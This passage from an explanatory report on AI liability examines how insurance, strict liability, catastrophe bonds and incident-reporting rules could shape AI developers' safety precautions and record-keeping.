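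Members of a mutual insurer pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason to watch each other. They could also lend the insurer engineers who understand the technology. But AI companies would then own the insurer that judged their models. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer may prefer low safety standards across the industry, because companies can meet them more easily and are then less likely to lose in court. Trout therefore thinks insurance works better with strict liability.

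The study also questions how much limited assets matter. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much without going bankrupt. In 2025 it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, though figures for companies growing this fast soon go out of date. Trout puts more weight on the race for customers and on overconfident founders. If that is right, the threat of a larger bill might change a developer's behaviour less than the simple example suggests. An insurer could have more effect by refusing cover until the developer took a particular precaution.

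### Losses that insurers can't predict or pay

Car insurers can set premiums from millions of past accidents, but no such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI. Trout cites two scholars, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who argue that insurers will struggle to tell one AI company's risk from another's. They may have to set premiums by crude measures such as the size of the business. In the running example, a premium based on size would not encourage the $40 million precautions, though it could discourage a company from expanding too fast.

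Trout replies that insurers can still demand particular safeguards, just as cyber insurers require clients to use more than a password to log in. Trout also finds that insurers have priced some rare disasters reasonably well, including nuclear accidents, when they knew what to worry about. They did badly with dangers they had not seriously considered, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the long business closures of the Covid pandemic. Insurers, governments and developers could all make the same mistake with AI.

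High prices are a more immediate obstacle. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover for about 6% to 10% of the policy limit. At that rate, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million. They would probably refuse to sell cover above about $500 million. Existing policies almost certainly exclude nuclear and radiological harms and the failure of critical infrastructure. Unless the law forbids such exclusions, even a well-insured developer could lack cover for the harms that matter most for its safety determination.

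Investors could supply some of the missing money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive regular payments from the developer and can lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme for losses that private insurance can't cover, with developers charged according to their risk. The government would have to estimate each developer's risk, but like private insurers, it lacks a record of past losses. No insurer or government could compensate people for a disaster that destroyed it too, so a premium for risks on that scale can act only as a tax on taking them.

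### Why a company might keep fewer records

Careful safety determinations depend on staff writing down their doubts. If an evaluator writes that a model has probably crossed a danger threshold and the company releases it anyway, that note could become the best evidence against the company in court. Managers might then encourage staff to raise such concerns only in conversation, or skip a test because they would rather not know the result.

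Publishing a candid account of an accident carries a similar risk. LASST's complaint quotes OpenAI's own description of the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and other developers may conclude that a vaguer report would have been safer. They may also hesitate to invite examiners, because courts can demand an examiner's report, as in the Capital One case.

Trout notes that a company can reduce its liability without reducing harm, for example by destroying records of its negligence. Insurers profit whether a client reduces harm or only its liability, and some in cyber and employment insurance have helped clients with legal manoeuvres instead of better precautions. Trout considers this the most serious way insurance can fail as a form of regulation.

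Strict liability gives companies less reason to hide carelessness, because victims don't have to prove it. But a company may still want to hide evidence that its model caused the harm. The EU's new directive addresses this by letting courts presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. State laws that require incident reports also help by making it risky for companies not to report.

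In the United States, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. A similar rule could keep an AI developer's prompt incident reports from being used against it in court, while leaving it liable for any harm that victims could prove with other evidence.
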